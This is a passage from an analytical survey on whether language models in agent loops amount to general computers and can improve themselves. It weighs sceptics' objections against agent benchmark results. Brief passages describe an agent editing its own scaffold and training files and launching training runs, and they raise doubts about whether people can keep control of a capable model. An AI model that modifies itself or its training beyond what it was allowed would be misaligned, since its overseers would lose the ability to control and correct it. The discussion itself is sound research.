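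In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that seems to contradict the result of Schuurmans and colleagues but is compatible with it. They show that no single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do arithmetic on expressions of every length if it stores numbers with limited precision. Their transformer has to take in the whole growing text, and with enough text its rounded position markers start to repeat. Schuurmans and colleagues avoid this by showing the model only a small piece at a time. Qiao and colleagues also prove that transformers become universal when a loop gives them a memory and a few simple tools.

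They tested the practical difference on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. Each model either worked through an expression in one reply or ran in a loop that chose one operation, computed it and wrote the result back. On expressions with 30 operations, the loop scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher on the three models tested. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because every extra call was another chance to make a mistake. For GLM4.5-air, the loop cut mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted or cut-off replies rose from 11 to 90.

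### What universality leaves open

The universality results show that a text model in a loop can, in principle, perform any computation that other computers can. They don't show that it will do so quickly or reliably, or that it will select the right computation. Schuurmans's construction calls a 540-billion-weight model once for each step of a machine designed to be small rather than fast. It also failed with some other models, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". Universality isn't evidence of intelligence either, since most general-purpose programming languages are universal, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

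Even an untrained model can pass the test. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) took language models with random weights and trained separate networks to translate symbols into and out of a form the models could use. Untrained models above a certain size correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a universal system. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language. They add that when a model fails at a task, the prompt is in principle at fault. That may be true, but finding the right prompt could be as hard as solving the problem by other means.

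Nor does universality amount to autonomy. A laptop is a general-purpose computer, and it can sit idle until its owner opens a program.

### From running a program to rewriting it

In Schuurmans's construction, the model's replies can change the memory that holds the prompts. A reply that put new text in entry A would rewrite one of the machine's own instructions. His program never does this, but the software would allow it.

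Good's argument for an intelligence explosion explains why changes of this kind might build on one another. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people, and its successors would do it better still.

The argument begins with a machine that already outdoes people at everything, so it doesn't show how a weaker system would get that far. It also leaves open how large each improvement would be. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

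Language models make Good's argument more concrete because much of a language agent's design, including its scaffold, is already text. The core of mini-swe-agent fits easily in a context window. An agent that can repair a median function can use the same tools to open and edit its own loop. Drexler noted that one of a model's roles could be to design how the roles are arranged, which would also be a change to the agent's own design.

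Weights are harder to change this way, since a model couldn't usefully write out billions of numbers one by one. But the training programs, their settings and, for a text-only model, the training examples are all text. Several of the choices on Gwern's list, including the data, the learning rate and the network design, are set in these files. An agent with enough hardware and permission could edit the files, start a training run with a shell command and have its scaffold load the new weights.

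Editing a file is much easier than knowing which edit will help. The agent that repaired the median function could run a test and get the result in moments. But it would have to run the whole agent on many tasks to judge a new scaffold, and it would have to train new weights before it could judge them. The view that text and a loop are enough for self-improvement therefore depends on a quick and reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones, and neither Good's argument nor the universality proofs provide one.

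## The view that predicting text is too little for either

Sceptics think a text predictor lacks more than a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Yann LeCun thinks it lacks a model of the physical world, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think it lacks meaning. Subbarao Kambhampati argues that it can't check its own plans, and Richard Sutton argues that it doesn't learn from the results of its actions. Hector Zenil and Eryk Salvaggio have separate doubts about self-improvement. These critics don't agree on what to build instead, and Kambhampati has changed his account as models have improved.

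### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to build "world models". A world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that follows:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A system with such a model can simulate many sequences of actions and carry out only the one with the best predicted result. LeCun described this use in an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026). He wants to train these systems on video, audio and other noisy data, and regards language models as more or less a dead end.

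One of his arguments is a calculation, set out in a Chinese news report, Yang (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

A small child has taken in as much raw data by sight as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

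The calculation is right, but it counts bytes, and most of what a child sees at any moment repeats what the child saw a moment earlier. People blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and reason as well as anyone else, though they do learn from touch, sound and movement. The calculation shows that models and children learn from very different data, but not how much of the child's data intelligence requires.

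LeCun's evidence from machines is stronger. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. ifeng's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. He and Randall Balestriero also claim in a published study that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026).

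All this limits a text-only agent only if its task depends on physical signals. A household robot's does. The agent that repaired the median function worked in a world of files and test reports, which reached it as text. It also needed less foresight than a driver, because it could run a command, read the result and undo the change. LeCun's own target is human-level intelligence, and in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* he agrees that present models are useful. A system can pursue a goal unaided through many steps while falling well short of that level. (His separate argument, that small errors multiply over a long output, would affect software agents too.)

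Not all the sceptics agree with his remedy. Kambhampati thinks building world models from video alone is the wrong approach, according to Audible's description of the podcast interview *Reasoning Models and Planning*.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller's objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) would apply even if the text covered every subject. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions (E) with communicative intents (I), the things speakers want to get across. Intents are usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because its training data contains only the expressions.

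In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, A, in place of the other. It manages small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that usually follows such messages, though it couldn't build one. Later a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to send.

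Bender still holds this position. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines".

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the message in which A asks how to fend off a bear with sticks, and its replies were useless. Today's chat models give sensible advice. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because their claim is about understanding, and the training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. But A needs usable advice, whether or not the model understands it, and an agent's success likewise depends on what it does.

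The argument rests on the model receiving only form. Bender and Koller discuss a model trained on Java programs but never shown what the programs do when run. They accept that unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, would supply part of the missing information. An agent loop supplies much more of it, because the model sees what the computer did after each command. In the octopus example, this would be like letting the octopus build a catapult on the seabed and see whether it worked. This feedback helps with the meaning of commands and programs, but much less with the meaning of "coconut", because the model still knows coconuts only from what people have written.

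### Plans that something else has to check

Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, tested what models could do without such reports. In a formal planning task, the model gets a starting situation, a list of permitted actions with their effects, and a goal, so software can check exactly whether its plan works. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 tasks about stacking blocks, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Changing the names makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. The researchers concluded that the models were retrieving plans similar to ones in their training text.

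In one experiment, reviewing its own attempts made GPT-4's results worse, because it passed over correct answers and ended on wrong ones. The task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, and GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Kambhampati and colleagues also concluded that a model that can't recognise a good plan can't make its own training data by writing plans and grading them. In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and outside programs check them.

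Newer language models can plan, contrary to the claim that language models can't. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, and checked every plan with outside software.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
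| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best of three conventional planners | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also accept images, but the tasks and plans were text. Some tasks had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the usual benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the scrambled names, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks when the names were scrambled. The conventional planners still need far less computing power, typically only seconds on a single processor core.

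An outside solver still helps some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 did much better on four domains, three of them from Kambhampati's benchmarks, when a pipeline turned each task into formal planning code for a solver. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

Kambhampati attributes the improvement to the reinforcement learning that reasoning models now get, in which an outside program scores each attempt by its final answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's weights. On this account, the model still relies on an outside checker, but during training rather than when it answers.

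The same paper warns against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached an answer. Kambhampati's group trained networks to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. Networks trained on steps from other mazes did as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. So a plausible chain of reasoning is poor evidence that a plan is sound.

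Only one part of the 2024 argument still holds, the claim that reliable judgement has to come from outside the model. This is a serious objection to a model grading itself, but a less serious one to an agent loop, which can often check its work with a compiler or a test suite. The objection is strongest where no such checker exists, such as in deciding whether a research question is worth asking.

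### Learning from consequences

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to how language models learn. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a system which predicts what will happen can compare its prediction with what does happen, and that language models have no such "ground truth". Patel objected that a model, if asked, will predict what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

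His position combines a claim about training with a claim about use. The first is that models imitate people. This describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning follows a different rule. If the model produces an attempt y with probability p(y), and the attempt earns the score r(y), training pushes the weights in the direction

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇log p(y)]

Pretraining uses the same term, ∇log p, but on text that people wrote. Here the model writes the text, and the result of each attempt determines how much weight that attempt gets in training. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the model in effect imitates its own successes. Similarly, Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as close to ordinary fine-tuning on filtered attempts. Even so, a model that learns which repairs pass a test is learning from the consequences of its attempts.

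Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, they answer that people still choose what the model practises on. Javed asks who would generate the training data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so training can't cover it in advance and an agent has to keep learning wherever it ends up.

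Sutton also claims that the weights never change once people start using the model. Javed grants exceptions, such as the coding company Cursor, which, as he understands it, collects data from many users and then updates its models' weights in one batch. He considers this inefficient because users can't teach their own copy something specific. Updating a model on one example at a time is harder because it damages what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks the solution is a separate learning rate for each weight and a steady supply of new, randomly initialised units. Javed adds that developers would have to train a model this way from the start.

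An agent can also keep a lesson as text. Javed accepts that new text in the context window changes a model's next prediction, but still wants the weights to be able to change. For a fact such as the command that runs a project's tests, it hardly matters whether the lesson is stored in a note or in the weights, and a note is easier to correct. Notes would help much less with Javed's example of a drone that steers by echo, because nobody could write down most of what it would need to learn. Sutton's argument is therefore strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. He estimates that language is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

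### Training on one's own output

A model can write any amount of text, so it might seem able to improve by training on what it writes. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this isn't enough by itself. Let Q be the probabilities that a model gives to different texts, and R those of a successor trained to predict text drawn from Q. The successor's expected loss is

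E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the first model's output is and doesn't depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the first model. It is zero only when the two match, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

With a limited sample, the copy tends to get worse. If each generation reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average. With 100 outputs per generation, that chance falls by half, on average, after 69 generations. This calculation models resampling, not neural networks, but experiments on "model collapse" have found related damage in trained models.

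Zenil and colleagues also discuss the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing fixed data can't add information about the world that the data didn't contain. They warn against overstating this limit. The factors of a large number are implicit in the number, but finding them can take enormous effort. A model could likewise become more capable by working out what follows from its existing data.

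The conclusion that self-training fails depends on a closed loop, in which nothing independent of the model judges its output. Zenil and colleagues list many loops that aren't closed. A chess program can generate every game it trains on, but the rules still determine who won. Proof checkers and test suites provide a similar independent check for mathematics and code. Outside data can also correct the model, even if its share of each update shrinks towards zero, provided the sum of those shares grows without limit. In their simplest model, if outside data makes up 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of successive updates, the original error disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains permanently.

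The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that trains on its own repairs once they pass tests. An agent that must also improve its tests is a harder case. If the same model proposes changes and judges them, a rising score may mean only that its judgments match its proposals more often.

The paper's other half compares language models with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. A mixture of predictors that gives a simple symbol-counting method a weight of one tenth can never fall behind that method by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on digits produced by small programs. After 24 symbols, the best version trailed the counting method by 4.5 bits and the median version trailed it by 36.5, both above that limit. The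 largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the test provides little direct evidence about frontier models.

They think real self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", or building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. A neural network that does this qualifies by their definition, and they describe Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as no longer purely statistical language models. A coding agent that writes and runs a program already does some of this, so their view is closer to that of the people who trust the loop than their title suggests.

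### Whose self-improvement it is

The technology writer Salvaggio starts from the word "self". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. But if staff choose the experiments, and the company buys the chips and pays for the training run, then the company is improving itself, and the model is one of its parts.

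Salvaggio's main concern is the source of the signal that defines what counts as better for a system. Models have improved fastest at tasks that software can mark right or wrong, such as coding. This doesn't show that they are improving at choosing which tasks to attempt. In an experiment he describes, researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, and the papers' human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental set-up, but they used feedback poorly and continued with approaches that were plainly failing.

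Ren and colleagues' definition settles part of this question by excluding changes that staff make, and therefore much of what happens at an AI company. But the speed of progress doesn't depend on whether it counts as self-improvement. If staff and models together produced better models at an ever-increasing rate, the result could resemble Good's intelligence explosion even if no model improved itself alone.

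So the argument depends on whether people are still needed to choose the tasks and judge the results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, Wen (2026) finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones. Wen finds none that has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

### Where the views predict different things

Those who regard a text model as a tool, those who think text and a loop are enough, and the sceptics disagree on seven points that evidence could settle:

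1. **Is text enough to perceive and act?** LeCun expects text models to fail where success depends on signals that nobody has put into words. Defenders of the loop expect tools to turn enough of the world into text.
2. **Which parts turn a chat interface into an agent?** For Karnofsky it is the step that executes the output. Kambhampati's work points to the outside checker, and Sutton's to training on consequences. Removing one part at a time from a working agent would show how much each contributes.
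3. **Do long runs hold together?** If errors accumulate, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer. If feedback lets the agent correct them, it should fall more slowly.
4. **Does a chat window keep a capable model from acting?** Karnofsky relied on people to examine a plan before carrying it out. Yudkowsky doubted that they could judge it, and Armstrong that they would stay in control.
5. **Can a model with fixed weights improve the software around it?** Sutton's argument predicts that saved text will be a poor substitute for learning. A rewritten scaffold that did better on unfamiliar tasks would count against him.
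6. **Can a model improve its own weights?** Zenil and colleagues predict no dependable gain from pure self-imitation, and allow for gains when something independent scores the output.
7. **Does each gain speed up the next?** Good expected it to. Salvaggio expects the choice of tasks to hold the process back. The test is whether an improved system makes the next improvement faster with the same staff and hardware.

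## Whether text alone is enough to perceive and act

Most leading agents are a poor test of LeCun's doubts about text, because they run on models that also accept images, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. But a few developers have built models for agent work that accept only text.

### Models that take only text

The clearest case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in two sizes in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as "text-only models", trained on a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens. Further training taught them to use a web browsing tool, a Python notebook and any other functions a programmer describes to them.

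The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM-5 series. Its guides to *GLM-5.1* and *GLM-5.2* list text as the only input and output. The guide to *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, states that the model "currently supports text-only inputs". Z.ai has a separate model for images and video, GLM-5V-Turbo, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*.

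Secondary accounts disagree about whether DeepSeek V4 accepts images. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents the April 2026 release as a preview of two language models and says the company is still working on adding multimodal abilities. The April models were therefore text-only, though later updates may accept other inputs.

### Results beside models that read images

Resolving real GitHub issues is the most familiar test. On SWE-bench Verified, the human-vetted set of 500, gpt-oss-120b resolved 62.4%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which also accepts images, resolved 68.1%. The smaller gpt-oss model, which can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, managed 60.7%. On Tau-Bench Retail, where a model acts as a shop's customer service agent and has to call the right functions, gpt-oss-120b came out slightly ahead of o4-mini, 67.8% to 65.6%. (OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-120b for self-improvement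 and placed it below the company's threshold for high capability.)

By spring 2026, the gap in software repair had almost closed. The table combines figures from *DeepSeek-V4* and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.1*. The first two models accept only text, and the other three also accept images.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
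| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | – | 80.8% | – | 80.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.4% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | – | $5,634 | $8,018 | $6,144 | $911 |

SWE-Bench Pro contains longer and harder software tasks than SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line in an isolated environment and checks what it did there. DeepSeek ran its coding tests with just two tools, a shell and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps per task.

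In Vending-Bench 2, the model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It has to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It also faces late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GLM-5.1 made less than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 but six times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) lists its predecessor's final balance as $4,432. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, ran those trials independently, according to the *GLM-5* model card.

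The table shows that a model can do this work without ever accepting an image. It doesn't measure what sight adds to a task, because even the models that can read images worked through text. Small differences between scores mean little, because the scaffold also affects them. GLM-5.1 scored 63.5% on Terminal-Bench with one scaffold and 69.0% with Claude Code, a 5.5-point difference, larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the row.

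Z.ai's August 2026 results look just as close. The *GLM-5.3* model card lists a score of 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for GLM-5.3, against 88.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, a software test that Z.ai ran with mini-swe-agent, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9%, Fable 5 scored 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%.

One row of that card comes from an outside tester, Artificial Analysis. Its GDPval-AA v2 compares models head to head on tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769, Fable 5 scored 1,743 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,730. On the usual Elo scale, a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 are close to tied.

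Independent researchers found a much wider gap on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a broken analysis pipeline or rebuilding a program from examples of its output. They counted a task as solved if the model earned at least 95% of the available credit. GLM-5.3 solved 12 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 37.

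A lack of vision probably doesn't explain this gap, since every model worked through a single terminal session, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can read images, solved only 15. More likely, Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become too easy to separate the best models, as all eight in Z.ai's table score between 81% and 89%. The longer tasks leave more room for differences in persistence and debugging. Even on these, the models' scores are closer when partial credit is counted. On the 47 tasks that mostly came from the benchmark's first version, the smaller DeepSeek V4 model, V4 Flash, earned an average of 0.53 out of 1, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 0.54.

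### Eight hours on one task

The longest unattended run documented for one of these models lasted eight hours. Z.ai asked GLM-5.1 to build a Linux desktop as a web application, from a single prompt and with no starter code. According to The Decoder, the model reviewed its output after each round and decided what was still missing. The result had a working file browser, terminal, text editor, system monitor, calculator and some games. Z.ai overstates the result in its guide by calling it "a complete Linux desktop system", since the web application only imitates one.

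In another run, GLM-5.1 spent 655 rounds and more than 6,000 tool calls speeding up a vector database, a program that finds similar entries in large collections. Around round 90, it changed the database to group similar entries first instead of searching every one. Around round 240, it added a stage of rough sorting before the precise search. The database reached 21,500 queries a second. Claude Opus 4.6 had set the previous record of 3,547 in a test limited to 50 rounds, so the sixfold difference reflects the number of rounds as much as the model.

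Z.ai ran both demonstrations itself. Running for eight hours is also different from having an eight-hour time horizon, which the evaluator METR bases on how long tasks take a skilled person. Z.ai's settings for GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 allow up to ten hours per attempt, but that doesn't show that any attempt ran that long.

Unlike the database run, the desktop run had no number to improve. GLM-5.1 doesn't accept images, so it couldn't see the desktop it was building. It could read the code, run it and check that a command opened a window, but it would have had to use coordinates to work out whether that window hid the one behind it. Z.ai lists reliable self-assessment on tasks without clear metrics among the model's remaining problems, and making a desktop look right is a good example of such a task.

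### How a text-only model uses a computer

The command line is the easy case because it is already text. Web pages are nearly as easy, since a page reaches the browser as source code that contains its words, links and form fields. A tool can pass the model either the code or only the readable words. The browsing tool that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use has commands to search and to open a page.

Ordinary desktop programs are harder, since they draw their buttons and menus on a screen. Many of them also describe those buttons and menus to screen readers, the software that reads a display aloud to blind people. This description, the accessibility tree, gives the role, label and state of each element. For an online shopping basket, a scaffold might pass the model something like this:

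```
[11] heading  "Your basket"
[12] text     "1 kettle, £24.00"
[13] textbox  "Discount code"   (empty)
[14] button   "Apply"
[15] button   "Pay now"         (disabled)
```

The model writes `click 14`, and the scaffold finds element 14 and clicks it. A model that works from a screenshot has to recognise the button in the image and give its position, for example 812 pixels across and 430 down.

An accessibility tree contains only what the program's developers put there. If they gave a button an icon but no label, the model may learn only that there is a button. A chart may appear as a single entry marked "image", and a drawing program may expose its menus but not the drawing. A long page can also produce a tree of many thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task.

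### The same tasks with text and with screenshots

Xie and colleagues compared text and screenshots as input in OSWorld (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software, including a spreadsheet, a mail program and an image editor. GPT-4o, which accepts images, completed 11.4% of the tasks with the accessibility tree alone, 5.0% with screenshots alone, and 11.2% with both. People completed about 72%. Models working from screenshots often failed because they misplaced mouse clicks, a mistake a model can't make when it names an element by its number.

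These results are from 2024, and models have since become much better with screenshots. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of OSWorld. The 2024 experiment therefore doesn't show which input works better now. It does suggest that the tree contained most of the information GPT-4o could use, because adding the screenshot didn't help.

Text alone works less well for tasks that depend on pictures. VisualWebArena (Koh et al., 2024) contains 910 web tasks that involve visual information, such as finding a product that matches a photograph. GPT-4 completed 7.3% of them from text alone and 12.8% when a separate model wrote captions for the images. GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, completed 15.1% when given an image of the page. People completed 88.7%.

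Captions therefore supplied about 70% of the improvement that came with direct access to the images:

(12.75 − 7.25) / (15.05 − 7.25) ≈ 0.7

In the captioned version, GPT-4 still received only text, but the system as a whole was no longer text-only because a captioning model read the images. Surrounding software can give a text-only model access to almost any kind of signal, provided something else does the perceiving and puts the relevant details into words. Selecting those details is the hard part. For example, the caption "a red bicycle" doesn't help with a task about a scratch on the bicycle's frame.

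### Minecraft through code

Voyager, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is an early example of an agent acting in a three-dimensional world that its model never saw. GPT-4 played Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, entirely through text. Software described the character's health and belongings, the nearby blocks and animals, and the time of day. GPT-4 chose a task that suited the character's situation and wrote a short JavaScript program to do it.

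The game ran the program and returned the outcome, including any error messages. If the program failed, GPT-4 rewrote it. A second call to GPT-4 used the game's report to judge whether the task was complete. Programs that worked were saved in a library with written descriptions, while GPT-4's weights stayed the same. Later tasks could call these programs, so one for fighting a zombie could become part of a larger program.

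In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods such as ReAct. It was the only method tested that got as far as diamond tools, though it did so in only one of three runs. When the step that judged success was removed, the number of different items fell by 73%.

A sceptic could point to two kinds of help that Voyager had. An existing programming library, Mineflayer, handled low-level movement, so GPT-4 could direct the character to a tree without working out each step or jump. The game also reported its state exactly, including the coordinates of nearby trees, which an agent in a real forest wouldn't be given.

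Voyager's lack of vision became a problem when it had to build things. GPT-4 couldn't tell whether a house looked right, so Wang and colleagues had people look at the structure and describe what was wrong with it. With that feedback, Voyager built a house and a portal. The people turned visual information into text, as the captioning model does in VisualWebArena.

### What text reaches badly

Appearance is still a weak point for text-only models. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, using human judges who didn't know which model had produced each result. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time and did particularly well on task completion and content quality. But *DeepSeek-V4* states that the look of the model's presentation slides has "substantial room for improvement".

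A text model can write a slide as code and calculate from the coordinates whether two boxes overlap, but that calculation doesn't show whether the colours clash or whether viewers will look at the wrong place first. DeepSeek's result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because a model that reads images can also make ugly slides.

Image analysis was one of the two lowest-scoring areas in Li and colleagues' evaluation, with an average reward of 0.31 across all models. The other was scientific computing, at 0.30, which includes much work that involves no images. Agents could write programs to analyse the image files, and models that could read images had to use the terminal like the rest. The low image-analysis score therefore doesn't show how much a text-only model loses by being unable to see images.

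The limits of text alone are clearest in physical work. In SayCan (2022), Google researchers used the language model PaLM to help choose a kitchen robot's next action from a list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. Separately trained networks used the robot's cameras to estimate which skills could succeed at that moment and to move the arm. Across 101 instructions, the system chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time.

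Speed is also a problem. The models that Li and colleagues tested took between 23 and 141 seconds per step on average, with reasoning set to high. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 320 metres in 23 seconds. This is partly an engineering problem, since a smaller model with less reasoning would answer much faster, and slowness affects image-reading models too. But before a text model could begin, someone would still have to describe each moment of traffic in words without leaving out anything that mattered.

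### How far this answers the sceptics

LeCun's narrower claim, that text is a poor way to handle raw physical signals, is still consistent with this evidence. The stronger claim, that a model needs experience of the physical world before it can competently carry out tasks with many steps, doesn't fit the results for software, where GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 repaired real programs about as well as image-reading models from the same time.

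GLM-5.3 provides a more direct test, because Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. In part of that training, the model worked in environments where it had to diagnose slow software, run experiments and deliver a measurable improvement, while separate programs scored the outcome. *GLM-5.3* reports that the model's score rose from 46.2% to 66.9% on DeepSWE and from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. The model gained no new kind of input, so a lack of vision wasn't what had held GLM-5.2 back on those tasks. This fits Sutton's emphasis on learning from consequences better than LeCun's emphasis on video.

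None of these comparisons isolates the effect of vision. Opus 4.6 made more money than GLM-5.1 in the vending simulation, but the two models also differ in data, training and probably size, any of which could explain the result. Training on images might also improve a model's reasoning about space or objects when it later works only in text. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in whether their training data included images, then giving both the same text-based agent tasks.

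Bender and Koller's objection is harder to test this way. A text-only model's training data came from people who could see and touch things, so the model may be relying on their experience. Voyager also got feedback from the game, where a program for collecting wood either put some in the character's inventory or returned an error. GPT-4 still had no contact with real wood, just as the octopus had none with coconuts, but this made little difference in the game except when the task was to build something that had to look right, such as a house.

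Whether text is enough for a job depends in practice on whether some tool can report everything that matters in words, and in time to act. This doesn't match up neatly with whether the work is digital or physical. Much of running a vending machine business consists of orders, prices and messages, which text conveys well, while a text model struggles to judge a slide even though it exists only on a computer.

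## Which parts turn a chat interface into an agent

An agent loop lets a model keep working after each reply, while an ordinary chat window waits for a person to respond. GLM-5.1 needed such a loop to spend eight hours building a desktop. Current agents also differ from a chat window in their tools, memory, triggers, accounts, budgets and approval rules, and in how developers trained the model. Only the training changes the model's weights. The other differences are in the scaffold or how people set it up, so a developer can usually change one without changing the others.

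Two current products have nearly all of these parts. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* tells readers to get three things: access to one of Anthropic's models, a WhatsApp account for messaging the agent, and a machine that stays on. Dots, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

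None of the parts below depends on images, because timers, emails, file contents and a person's approval can all reach a model as text. OpenAI's agents aren't text-only, though. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, uses screenshots to navigate web pages.

### Tools

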